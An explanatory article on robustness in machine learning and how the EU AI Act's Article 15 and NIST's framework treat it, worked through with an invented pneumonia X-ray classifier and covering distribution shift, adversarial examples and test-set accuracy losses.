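# Robust machine learning and the rules that hold AI systems to account

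## What is robustness, and why does accountability depend on it?

Robustness, in machine learning, is the degree to which a system keeps a stated level of performance when its inputs or surroundings change. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems often do very well on cases that resemble their examples and much worse on cases that don't. That gap long concerned mainly researchers, but it now concerns lawyers and inspectors too, because the European Union's AI Act lists robustness among its requirements for high-risk systems and somebody has to decide what meets that requirement.

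### A pneumonia classifier and its data

From here on, the example is a classifier that flags chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia, sold to hospitals by an invented company. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Researchers have built classifiers of this kind. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested them on 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems.

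The AI model is the trained component, which takes in the pixels and returns a score. The AI system is the whole product around it: the software that fetches the image from the X-ray machine, the worklist that moves flagged patients to the top, the radiologist's screen, and the fallback for images that the model cannot read. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that failures can arise between these parts as well as inside the model. For example, a software update that shrinks images slightly differently could make the scores less accurate, even though the model itself has not changed.

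To build the model, engineers collect X-rays that already carry a diagnosis and split them at random into three parts. An algorithm sets the model's parameters from the first part, the training data. The engineers use the second, the validation data, to choose between settings, and hold back the third, the test data, to estimate how often the finished model will err. That estimate assumes that future cases follow the same distribution as the collected ones, as Freiesleben and Grote (2023) explain in *Beyond generalization*. A distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs, including how many patients have pneumonia, how old they are, and which machines took the images. If the hospital's patients or machines differ from those in the training data, there is a distribution shift, and the model's error rate at the hospital may differ from the estimate.

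### The four parts of a robustness claim

The obvious definition of robustness is that small changes in input cause small changes in output. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *Lost in Vagueness* but find it too abstract to use, because testing it requires first deciding which changes count as small and which output must stay stable. They therefore distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and add that both depend on where the system operates.

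Freiesleben and Grote offer a definition with explicit blanks to fill. A target $T$ (usually performance) is robust to a modifier $M$ (the thing that changes) over a domain $D$ of changes, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$d(T,\ T_{do(M=m)}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between performance before and after the change, and $do(M=m)$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, actually or hypothetically, rather than just observing that value. Suppose $T$ is the share of pneumonia cases that the classifier flags, $M$ is the make of X-ray machine, $D$ is a list of five makes, and the tolerance $\alpha$ is 0.03. If the share falls by 0.10 on one make and not at all on the other four, the classifier is not robust in this sense, even though the average fall of 0.02 is within the tolerance, because the definition requires every make to be within it.

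In a product, the natural source for the list of changes is the operating domain, meaning the conditions, users and inputs for which the company declares the system fit. This is broader than Freiesleben and Grote's "domain", which covers only the changes themselves. A usable robustness claim therefore includes which performance must hold, against which changes, within what tolerance, and in which operating domain.

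Without all four, "this system is robust" is compatible with nearly any measurement. Take a classifier whose detection rate for pneumonia is 5 percentage points lower on portable X-ray machines. It is robust if the tolerance is 6 points, but not if it is 3. It is also robust if the operating domain excludes portable machines, or if performance means the share of healthy patients it correctly does not flag and that share did not change. A salesperson could call the product robust and an inspector could deny it without either getting a fact wrong.

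For the example, the blanks might read as follows.

| Part | The X-ray classifier, version 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Performance | Sensitivity of 0.95 (share of pneumonia X-rays flagged) and specificity of 0.70 (share of other X-rays left unflagged) |
| Changes | Five named makes of X-ray machine absent from the training data; hospitals where pneumonia is rarer or more common; image noise up to a stated level |
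| Tolerance | Neither figure falls by more than 0.03 under any one of these changes |
| Operating domain | Frontal X-rays of adults, in wards and emergency departments, where a radiologist also reads every image |

The two performance figures are realistic. *LuAna*, a trial of chest X-ray software (protocol: *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*), uses a model that reached exactly these values on outside data for consolidation, the filled-in lung tissue that pneumonia often produces.

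Owotogbe and colleagues call a statement like the one in the table a robustness claim. The thresholds that follow from it (sensitivity of at least 0.92, specificity of at least 0.67) are its acceptance criteria. The company has to set these criteria before the test, because otherwise it could choose them to suit the result.

The tolerance also determines how many X-rays the test needs. By the usual normal approximation, measuring a sensitivity near 0.95 to within 0.03 takes about 200 X-rays of patients with pneumonia for each change on the list. Getting that many would require about 600 X-rays at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, where Zech and colleagues found pneumonia on 34.2% of the images, and around 20,000 in their Indiana data, where the rate was 1.0%.

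Technical considerations don't settle how tight the tolerance should be. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much smaller tolerance for software that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

### Natural and deliberate change

Researchers call the changes in the table natural because nobody makes them to cause errors in the classifier. They are shifts in the patients or equipment, noise, blur, and sensor failure. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

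Other changes are deliberate. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. For example, adding noise that a person cannot see to a photograph of a harmless mole can lead a model to report a malignant tumour with high confidence. An attacker can also poison the training data by planting examples that give the finished model a weakness.

Random disturbances and deliberate attacks need separate tests because an attacker can search for the rare cases that cause failure. If only one random disturbance in a million fools the classifier, a hospital may never encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude more generally that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another.

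A claim about deliberate change also needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants, because nobody can test against attackers in general. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the X-ray classifier, a threat model might describe a fraudster who wants healthy patients flagged in order to bill for treatment, who can edit image files before the system receives them, and who cannot see the model's parameters. The threat model should not assume that attackers will limit themselves without a reason. Much research has looked only at alterations too small to notice, but Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) observe in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that people who write malicious software do not need to make it look almost identical to something harmless, as long as it gets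 past the detector.

A few shifts fit neither description well. If a hospital uses a model to decide who gets treated first, patients who distrust it may go elsewhere. The model's use would then have changed the population it is applied to, even though nobody attacked it.

### Accuracy, security and safety

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct, and it can be high while the thing that matters goes wrong. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a test of the commercial product ChestEye on 1,470 patients, gives an accuracy of 0.96 for consolidation. The product found 7 of the 14 cases. Since the other 1,456 patients had no consolidation, a program that never flagged anybody would have scored 0.99. (Fourteen cases are very few, and the true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73.)

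A model can also tell cases apart well on average and still lack robustness. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), the AUC was 0.940 on images that showed a chest drain and 0.770 on images without one. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed and worse on those who could still benefit from a diagnosis. Researchers call this kind of reliance on an incidental clue, here the drain, "shortcut learning."

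Conversely, a program that answers "no pneumonia" to everything is stable under every change but worthless. Tamponi and colleagues therefore assume that a system's performance under standard conditions has been established before anyone tests its robustness.

Security is protection against people who try to misuse, alter or steal from a system. It overlaps with robustness when an attack goes through the inputs, but otherwise a system can fail at one and not the other. A thief can copy the patient archive without changing the classifier's sensitivity. A classifier on an isolated network that no outsider can reach may still perform worse when the hospital buys a new X-ray machine.

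Finally, safety is about harm, so it depends on the whole system and how people use it. A classifier that keeps its sensitivity of 0.95 on every machine still misses one pneumonia in twenty. Radiologists who read every image may catch the missed cases, but if the hospital lets them skip unflagged images, some of those patients will go home untreated, even though the classifier is as robust as claimed. Conversely, a fragile model can be part of a fairly safe system if that system reliably sends doubtful images to a person.

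### How the research area formed

Robustness became part of a wider field, AI safety, in the mid-2010s. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016), treated accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, as a practical research problem. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017), at the AI laboratory DeepMind, built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents and sorted the failures by cause. A failure was a specification problem if the agent's reward did not match what the designers wanted, and a robustness problem if the reward was right but the agent still failed.

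In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues added assurance in an essay for DeepMind. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later based its own map of safety research on that essay. A CSET primer on the field explains that specification is about making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness is about keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance is about whether human operators can analyse and understand it. The primer also notes that control theory lets aircraft builders validate a design and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, while modern machine learning has no equivalent.

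In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues divided machine learning safety into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values) and external safety (risks in how people handle the systems). Robustness, as they define it, covers both adversaries and rare events, and no training set contains all the rare events a system could meet. In their example, a self-driving car must obey a stop sign unless the sign is printed on a shirt, painted on the side of a bus, or held upside down by a traffic officer.

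The main finding of the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) is that fitting learned components into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline. Safety engineers write requirements first, including requirements for the data, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly assume that someone has already collected the data. The report proposes benchmark data sets that divide a task into scenarios and assign a severity of harm to each. Developers could then try to reduce the risk, defined as harm multiplied by probability, below a set limit however common each scenario turned out to be. The report also criticises current evaluation because it mainly tests models rather than systems, and usually measures only accuracy.

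### Accountability and the held-out test

Accountability has a fairly strict meaning in political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar test to AI itself and concludes that it too often fails, since people cannot question or sanction it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, reject the idea of an accountable algorithm. An algorithm has no moral agency, they argue, and blaming it lets its makers and owners escape responsibility. Their view suits a commercial product better. The actor is then the company that sells the classifier or the hospital that uses it, and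 the forum might be a regulator, a court, or the patients the classifier failed to identify.

The company would usually show accuracy on held-out test data, but the pneumonia study shows why this is weak evidence. Zech and colleagues trained a model on pooled images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, where only 1.2% of X-rays showed pneumonia. On held-out images from the same two places, it reached an AUC of 0.931. A trivial rule that ranked patients only by hospital system scored 0.861, and a separate model could tell from the image alone which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A model could therefore do well on the test partly by recognising the hospital. When the researchers built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one site as at the other, the held-out score rose but performance in Indiana did not. The gap in performance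 between hospitals was statistically significant in three of their five comparisons, and they could not rule out other causes. Still, a random split could not have exposed the shortcut, because it works equally well on the training and test images.

In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) study smartphone navigation in mines. They treat the random-split result as an upper bound on performance and test on whole devices, people and time periods held out from training. In their view, whoever deploys a system owes the results of such tests to a forum, in Bovens's sense, as evidence.

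A second weakness would remain even with better data. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tumour detector with a tested accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. If it performs worse, they can call the shortfall a bug and treat bugs as an unavoidable part of software. Either way, nobody is held accountable. DeepMind (2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. A robustness claim helps because it supplies a specification for changed conditions. If version 2.1 falls to a sensitivity of 0.85 on one of the five named machines, the company has missed a threshold it set itself, and an inspector can ask it to explain why.

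The claim can also become an excuse. Cooper and colleagues warn that developers may correctly cite a mathematical guarantee while individual patients are still harmed within its margin, and may treat that margin as a fact of nature when people chose it. They add that a technical statement of robustness doesn't establish when a deviation calls for a remedy. Suppose the classifier drops to 0.90 on a sixth make of machine that the claim didn't cover. The company might have to withdraw the classifier, retrain it, or only warn the hospital, and the hospital may be at fault for connecting the machine. A contract or a law has to settle who is responsible and what they must do, because no test result can.

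## What do AI rules say about robustness?

In the European Union, the main rule on robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the market. The article sets no numerical limits, so the company behind the X-ray classifier cannot look up whether a fall of 0.03 in sensitivity is lawful. That depends on how authorities and courts interpret ordinary words such as "appropriate", "possible" and "consistently".

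### Which systems are high-risk, and when the duty begins

A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU product-safety law covers and that a third party must assess before sale. Annex I of the Act lists these laws, including the one on medical devices. A system is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which the law firm Arthur Cox summarises as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, but must document why. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contains practical examples for borderline cases.

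The X-ray classifier is itself a medical device, and software that helps diagnose pneumonia normally needs outside assessment, so it is high-risk under Annex I. It may also fall under Annex III, which covers triage systems for emergency patients, because it moves flagged patients up the worklist in emergency departments.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and a year later for products, but the technical standards meant to help companies comply came late. In July 2026, lawmakers therefore postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did not change the wording of Article 15.

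| High-risk system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Either of these, if the same type and model was on sale before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Systems already on sale and meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even without a design change |

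Under the third row, if the company first sells version 2.1 of the classifier in 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after August 2028 without meeting Article 15, although medical-device law still applies. If public hospitals count as public authorities, the 2030 deadline would apply to copies meant for them. Retraining the model to cope with a sixth make of X-ray machine would make it more robust, but might count as a significant design change and so trigger Article 15. If so, the company could put off meeting Article 15 by not retraining.

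The 2026 regulation may also narrow the duty for some products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. This could affect medical devices. For machinery, the Commission will write matching requirements into the machinery regulation instead of applying Article 15 directly. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. In her view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were already too demanding, and lawmakers have only postponed the problem.

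### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The article has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in them, six of which address risks specific to AI.

Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) interprets accuracy as performance in general, meaning the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The Commission took the same view when it requested the standards. For the classifier, sensitivity and specificity would therefore be relevant measures, and the share of correct outputs would not be enough on its own.

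Paragraph 2 creates a task for the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It was uncertain in April 2026 whether anyone was developing them, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The X-ray company would have to tell the hospital its 0.95 and 0.70 figures there. Paragraph 3 doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The robustness claim for version 2.1 could be included there almost unchanged.

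Paragraph 4 concerns accidental failure. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, and may use redundancy such as backup or fail-safe plans. In the hospital, a fail-safe plan could put images in order of arrival whenever the classifier returns no score.

The same paragraph covers systems that continue to learn after sale. Their outputs can influence the data they later learn from, which is called a feedback loop, and providers must remove or reduce the risk that this spreads biased results. The rule would apply if the company retrained the classifier every month on diagnoses that the classifier had influenced. The rule's wording does not cover a classifier with fixed parameters. However, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity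 in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a fixed model can also change the population it is later used on and so lose accuracy, which means its provider may still have to deal with feedback under paragraph 1.

Paragraph 5 concerns attacks. Systems must be resilient when unauthorised third parties exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

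- data poisoning, such as planting mislabelled X-rays in the training data;
- model poisoning, such as tampering with a pre-trained component that the company builds on;
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, such as an X-ray altered so that the classifier flags a healthy patient;
- confidentiality attacks, such as extracting information about the patients in the training data;
- model flaws.

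The last item is odd, because a flaw is not an attack and "model flaw" has no settled meaning in machine-learning research. Nolte and colleagues would limit the term to flaws that let someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. They suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when hand-written rules replaced the model. Data poisoning passes this test, since hand-written rules have no training data. A stolen password for the worklist server fails it, since the thief could reorder the patients no matter which program had read their images. The test works less well for altered images. A hand-written rule that flags bright patches in the lung would also fail if someone brightened the right pixels, yet paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples as specific to AI.

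### The unclear words, tried on the classifier

There is little authority on what the article means. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no case law, guidelines or adopted standards that clarify an "appropriate level of accuracy". The readings by Nolte and colleagues are therefore proposals, and some are more convincing than others.

The hardest question is how much robustness the Act requires, because paragraph 1 refers to an "appropriate" level and paragraph 4 to systems "as resilient as possible". Suppose the classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 on a new make of X-ray machine, and the company knows that 2,000 more training images would halve the drop. The company could call this level appropriate because the drop is within its tolerance of 0.03. But the classifier is not as resilient as possible, because the company could feasibly improve it by collecting the images. Nolte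 and colleagues treat paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as the specific rule, so that for robustness, "appropriate" means as resilient as possible. The company would then have to collect the images unless Articles 8 and 9 excuse it. A court could instead treat "appropriate" as a limit on paragraph 4, which would make a well-argued tolerance a much better defence.

Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient" to attacks, whereas the standard for accidents is "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for attacks is slightly lower, because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own errors. The wording could also support the opposite inference, since "as possible" excuses a provider from doing what is impossible and plain "resilient" does not. Their reading still seems better, because paragraph 5 also requires solutions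 "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

These differences make it important to know which paragraph applies, and on their reading that depends on intent. If a fault in the hospital's image software brightens one corner of an X-ray and the classifier wrongly reports pneumonia, that is a robustness problem under paragraph 4. If a fraudster makes the same change, it is a cybersecurity problem under paragraph 5. Only paragraph 4 mentions organisational measures, such as training staff. If the fraudster is a hospital employee with permission to handle the files, it is debatable whether that person is an "unauthorised third party".

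Another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, includes accidents in its definition of a cyber threat, which is any circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or people. A certificate under that law can count as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict, because the certificate may cover accidents as well as attacks, but the AI Act treats accidents as a matter of robustness, and the certificate doesn't count as proof of robustness. The 2026 regulation added a similar route through the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on digital products, but that law exempts medical devices and so wouldn't help the X-ray company.

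The drafting history explains some of the confusion. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, from which the Act grew, included resistance to attack under "technical robustness and safety". The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 draft of the Act, but recital 27, part of the explanatory preamble, still includes it under technical robustness. Scholars also use the term differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, interprets "robustness" in Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to bypass its safeguards, and discusses accidental failure separately.

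Another difficulty is that Article 15 regulates systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. For example, suppose the classifier flags 94% of the pneumonia images it receives, which is above the company's threshold of 92%, but the transfer software loses 4% of all images before they reach the model. The system then flags only about 90% of pneumonia cases and misses the threshold. Component tests would help the company find the cause, but because the duty applies to the system, a test of the whole chain seems indispensable.

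The choice of accuracy metric can also hide a failure. Researchers usually measure robustness as the difference in an accuracy metric before and after a change, and Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider. In a hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, if a classifier's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.70 while its specificity stays at 0.70, its overall accuracy falls by only a quarter of a percentage point. The classifier looks very robust when measured by overall accuracy, but it now misses 30 in 100 pneumonia patients instead of 5. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever metric makes its system look stable, and they want standards or Commission guidelines to restrict the choice.

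Finally, the Act does not define "consistently". One possible measure is the variance of a metric over time, but on its own this would rate a classifier stuck at a sensitivity of 0.80 every month as more consistent than one that improves from 0.93 to 0.97. Measured sensitivity also varies by chance, typically by about 3 percentage points if a hospital sees 50 pneumonia patients a month. Nolte and colleagues accept that some variation is unavoidable and that the permissible amount depends on context. It may be more natural to link the word to paragraph 3, so that a system performs consistently if it stays at or above the level its provider declared, allowing for sampling error.

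The Act doesn't define "lifecycle" either. The word could mean only the years a system is in use, or everything from design to retirement. The Act mostly exempts systems still in development, so the wider meaning would probably add only a duty to consider Article 15 while designing the system.

### Residual risk and the state of the art

Articles 8 and 9 keep "as resilient as possible" from meaning perfect. Under Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Article 9 requires a risk management system, which the provider must keep updating, and accepts that some risk will remain as long as the provider can judge it acceptable. It also lets providers balance the measures for different requirements against each other. That could matter if a version of the classifier that coped better with image noise did slightly worse on clean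 images. (Researchers disagree about whether robustness and accuracy must conflict in this way.)

Nolte and colleagues argue that some risk from attacks is unavoidable because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

The pneumonia cases that the classifier misses may be an acceptable risk if a radiologist reads every image, but would hardly be acceptable if radiologists skipped the images it doesn't flag. The company's operating domain excludes that use, but Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a busy hospital might skip those images. The company would have to address this misuse in the design, or at least warn against it.

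The state of the art can make the duty stricter or more lenient. Tamponi and colleagues understand it as good practice widely accepted at a given time, so a defence that researchers published last month is not yet compulsory. But once most makers of such classifiers test them on hospitals left out of the training data, a company that relies on a random split no longer meets that standard. Similarly, the company will struggle to argue that it did not need to collect the 2,000 extra images if competitors routinely collect such images.

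It is less clear how far providers may take cost into account. Article 9 requires them to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost. Under a comparable rule in British safety law, a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. European authorities could interpret the words "appropriate" and "acceptable" to allow something similar.

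### The voluntary American framework

In January 2023 NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is voluntary and carries no penalties. It groups organisations' work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In a July 2025 plan, the White House called for a revision, but the changes it listed concerned misinformation, diversity and climate change.

Under the framework, trustworthy AI should be, among other things, valid and reliable, safe, and secure and resilient. Robustness, the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, is part of validity and reliability. Resilience means withstanding unexpected events or changes, including hostile use, so NIST's terms separate accidents from attacks less sharply than Article 15 does. The framework sets no thresholds, and each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. The X-ray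 company could follow the framework with a tolerance of 0.03 or of 0.10. A hospital that wanted the stricter figure would have to write it into the contract.

NIST also works on measurement. In July 2026 it presented the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will supply exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Such grades would help a hospital compare products, but the hospital would still have to decide what grade is good enough.

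### Should the law set thresholds?

EU product laws normally state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards, so the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues go further and argue that uniform thresholds "cannot work" for the AI Act. Their example is a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. It should outperform dermatologists if it replaces yearly check-ups with them, but a lower level of performance may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

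No single legal minimum for sensitivity would suit every program that detects pneumonia. A minimum of 0.95 could ban a worklist aid that speeds up care while radiologists still read every image. A minimum of 0.90 would let a product that replaced radiologists send home one in ten patients with pneumonia. A program could also meet any minimum for sensitivity alone by flagging every patient. Lawmakers would have to set the specificity, the mix of patients and the list of changes too, which amounts to writing a separate technical standard for each use.

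Even similar products need different robustness tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of models that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers ran six kinds of adversarial attack on a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. A single robustness score would not have covered both adversarial attacks and X-rays from a different country.

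A fixed pass mark also creates a security problem because it gives attackers a fixed target. NIST (2026) has published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and it takes the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI security.

However, an open standard leaves the decision to the party that profits from a lenient answer. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, although the X-ray company would need an outside assessor. Tamponi and colleagues warn of arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. Two companies could sell carefully documented pneumonia classifiers with tolerances of 0.03 and 0.10, and a hospital would have no legal benchmark for calling the second one unsafe. An open standard also leaves honest providers unsure whether they have done enough.

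Standards may not solve this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard value judgements, such as how many missed cancers are tolerable, and expect the coming standards to describe procedures instead. The provider would then have to make those judgements, as would the enforcement authority in a dispute. EU drafting principles require product laws to be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance even when no standard exists, but Article 15 makes that difficult.

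The case against writing numerical thresholds into the statute is strong, but it doesn't show that providers can do without thresholds. Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the intended purpose. The X-ray company therefore has to set its threshold of 0.92 before the test, and an inspector can check that it did. However, the Act provides no public reference point for judging whether 0.92 was a reasonable choice.

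Tamponi and colleagues propose separate standards for each field, beneath a general standard with shared terms. Each field's standard would list the disturbances that matter there and the accepted ways to test for them, and a public repository would collect new methods between revisions. A standard for chest X-rays could then cover hospitals and machines absent from the training data, with guidance on tolerances. This seems the most promising approach, but it would require many more standards than Europe has produced so far. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that the standards bodies missed two deadlines for the general standards and had published only one, on quality management.

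## How much accuracy is lost when real data differ from the training data?

Guidance on tolerances for chest X-ray software would have to start from how much performance such models lose in unfamiliar hospitals. Researchers have measured such losses on X-rays and many other kinds of data, with results ranging from about 1 percentage point to more than 30. The size of the loss depends on what changed, which cases the testers counted and which measure they chose. It can also depend on chance, because two training runs of the same model can score equally on ordinary test data but very differently in a new hospital.

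### Types of shift

Let $X$ be the input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, and $Y$ the correct answer, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, default or repayment. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ describes how often each combination occurs. It splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X).$$

$P(X)$ is how common each kind of input is, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input.

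In a covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. If a hospital opens a ward for the elderly, its chest X-ray classifier receives more images of old lungs, but the probability of disease given any particular image is unchanged. This wouldn't harm a perfect model's predictions, but real models tend to fit common inputs better than rare ones, so they may make more errors when a formerly rare input becomes common.

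In a concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. During a recession, people with the same income and debts default more often, so a credit model trained in good years underestimates the risk. If a hospital starts to require a positive laboratory test before it records pneumonia, the correct answer changes for some X-rays even though the images are the same.

Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, for instance when pneumonia becomes more common in winter. It is easier to describe with the factors the other way round, as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$. $P(Y)$ changes, but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed because pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in any season. $P(Y \mid X)$ usually changes too, since a faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia when many patients have it, so the categories overlap. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, add that almost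 every real shift is a mixture of the three in unknown proportions.

The system's own decisions can cause any of these shifts. A lender never learns whether the applicants its model rejected would have repaid, so the next model trains only on people whom the old one approved. If the lender charges higher interest to applicants with poor scores, the larger payments may push some of them into default, in which case the prediction helped cause the default. Retraining the X-ray classifier on diagnoses that its own flags influenced creates a similar feedback loop, and Article 15 covers this case. Tests on data from before the launch can't measure such a loop, because it didn't exist yet.

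### Fewer sick patients, more false alarms

Label shift can make a product much less useful even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose both are 90% for a classifier that detects pneumonia, and 10% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are sick and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so half of its alarms are correct. At a hospital where 2% of patients have pneumonia, it would flag 18 of the 20 sick patients in 1,000 and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 alarms, or about 15.5%, would be correct.

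In general, with prevalence $\pi$ (the share of patients who have the disease),

$$\text{share of correct alarms} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

Doctors call this share the positive predictive value. Overall accuracy is 90% in both hospitals and gives no hint of the difference.

The effect is larger for version 2.1 of the X-ray classifier, which has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, about 62% of its alarms would be correct. At Indiana's rate of 1.0%, only about 3% would be correct. The company's robustness claim explicitly covers "hospitals where pneumonia is rarer", and the product would meet it, because the claim only limits how far sensitivity and specificity can fall. But a radiologist in Indiana might stop checking the alarms. A claim about hospitals with different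 patients should therefore also give the share of alarms that are correct at a stated prevalence.

### Rebuilt test sets and the straight line

Accuracy can fall noticeably even when researchers try to change nothing. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years. For ImageNet, the larger collection, they took pictures from the same website and a similar period, gave workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images. Every model did worse on the new images, losing 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

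Recht and colleagues concluded that the models lost accuracy because the new test images were slightly harder. If the cause had been a decade of tuning that fitted the models to the old images, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most. But on CIFAR-10 the best model lost 2.9 points and one of the oldest methods lost 12.5, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

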